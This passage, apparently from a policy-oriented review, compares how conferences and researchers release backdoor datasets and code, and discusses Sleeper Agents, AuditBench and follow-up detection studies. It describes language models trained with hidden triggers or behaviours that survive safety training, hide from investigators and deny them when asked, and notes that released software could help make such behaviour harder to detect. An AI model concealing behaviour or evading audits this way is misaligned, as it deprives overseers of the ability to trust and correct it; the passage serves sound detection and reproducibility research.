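Under these rules, Wu, Hong and colleagues would have had a good case for withholding their datasets but a weaker one for restricting their code. Lee and colleagues would have needed a different reason, since the fact that an attack is familiar does not explain why its files should stay private.

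The exception also seems to assume that secrecy will end once defences are in place, which could take years for large language models. USENIX's rules for the 2027 conference, which applied to papers submitted from August 2026, no longer mention defences. They list "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding material, and this reason is easier to invoke. Authors should still show the withheld material to reviewers in confidence if they can, so that at least a few independent people can check it. USENIX also made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages authors to include one.

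NeurIPS has stricter rules for benchmarks than for other papers. Its 2026 evaluations and datasets track requires authors to let reviewers access datasets and code without asking the lead researcher. Authors must make this material public by the deadline for final papers. If the main contribution is a tool or benchmark that people run, they must release its code.

NeurIPS allows controlled access to datasets in this track only if it is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must be quick, open to a large section of the public, and guaranteed to last for many years. Having a researcher personally review each request would almost certainly fail these conditions. It is less clear whether the danger of misuse could justify controlled access to poisoned data under a well-run system, because the only examples in the rules concern medical data.

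The general NeurIPS code of ethics gives more room for caution. Under it, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Papers also need enough information for others to reproduce the results, but a description may be sufficient. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language processing conferences, suggests controlling the release of models and publishing defences together with attacks.

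Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that the more secret the evidence is, the less it can support a claim that a very capable model is safe enough. Public evidence can support such a claim in full. Evidence that only a confidential panel or approved auditors can see gives strong but qualified support. If nobody outside can see the evidence, researchers may mention the result as context but may not use it to justify releasing the model.

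The same idea would be useful for detectors. When a company reports a perfect score on its own secret backdoored models, readers have to trust both the detector and the test. TrojAI's sealed scores deserved more trust because the people who ran the tests had not built the detectors.

### Language models with planted behaviours

The best-known example from an AI laboratory is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

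The models were versions of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so outsiders couldn't scan them. Cadenza Labs built an open-source version of the experiment. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) credits that version with making its research possible, and its developers released their own code, data and trained models under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Outsiders could therefore study models of this kind, but they could not check whether a detector that worked on the substitutes would work on Anthropic's originals.

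Anthropic took part in a much more open release, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it when asked. Some of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, but finding them is a similar problem.

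Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, training data, software for making more models, and an AI agent that investigates them. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. They did so because earlier work had provided only a handful of such models, too few to compare methods of finding hidden behaviour. The models seem unlikely to help an attacker much, since they play a fictitious assistant from an invented company.

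The case for publishing the software is less simple, because it can also be used to train models to resist investigation. The agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The best tools gave little benefit on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confession. Investigators need such difficult cases to practise on, but an attacker could use the same software to make their own model's hidden behaviour harder to find.

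Publishing the answers also means that nothing prevents researchers from tuning their tools to AuditBench's models. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours. Later researchers who want a fair test will have to set some models aside themselves, and readers will have to trust that they did.

Other researchers soon used the release. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first checked how clearly the smaller AuditBench models showed their planted behaviours. Only seven of the 13 they screened met the preregistered criteria. Outsiders could not have found this weakness in a sealed benchmark, and a detector might have been penalised for missing behaviours that were barely present. One of the six researchers works at Anthropic, so the check was not entirely external.

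Kane and colleagues then trained a small part of each model on examples related to its hidden behaviour. The seven models learned the new behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model did, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the adjustable weights. The researchers suggest that a company could offer this kind of training through an online service, which might let outside auditors examine models like the original sleeper agents while the weights stayed private.

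The same laboratory may follow different rules for different studies. Anthropic also took part in the 250-document poisoning study, which released no code or data. The difference from AuditBench can be defended, because investigators need models to practise on, while developers could act on the poisoning result after reading the paper.

### The arrangements compared

An organiser could combine these arrangements, for example by publishing the tool and a hash of the answers, keeping the seed secret, and releasing the test models after the contest. The table shows what each arrangement does on its own.

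| Arrangement | Building a backdoor | Evading a detector | Tuning to the test | Cost to other researchers | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | Postpones the help | Helps if developers use the time | Strong protection until release | Nobody can check the material until then | TrojAI, for test and holdout models |
| Open tool, secret draws | No protection | Almost none | Good protection if there are many possible triggers | Nobody can recreate the exact test until the organiser reveals the seed | TrojAI's early image rounds came close |
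| Code without poisoned models | Some protection if training is expensive | Little protection | None, unless these are the test models | They must pay for retraining, and results may differ | Peinemann and colleagues, though retraining is cheap |
| Access on request | Some protection against casual attackers | Some protection against casual attackers | Little protection | They depend on the owner's judgement and availability | Wu, Hong and colleagues, for their code |
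| Published hash | No protection | No protection | None alone, but it shows that hidden answers stayed the same | Almost none | Apparently no well-known backdoor benchmark |
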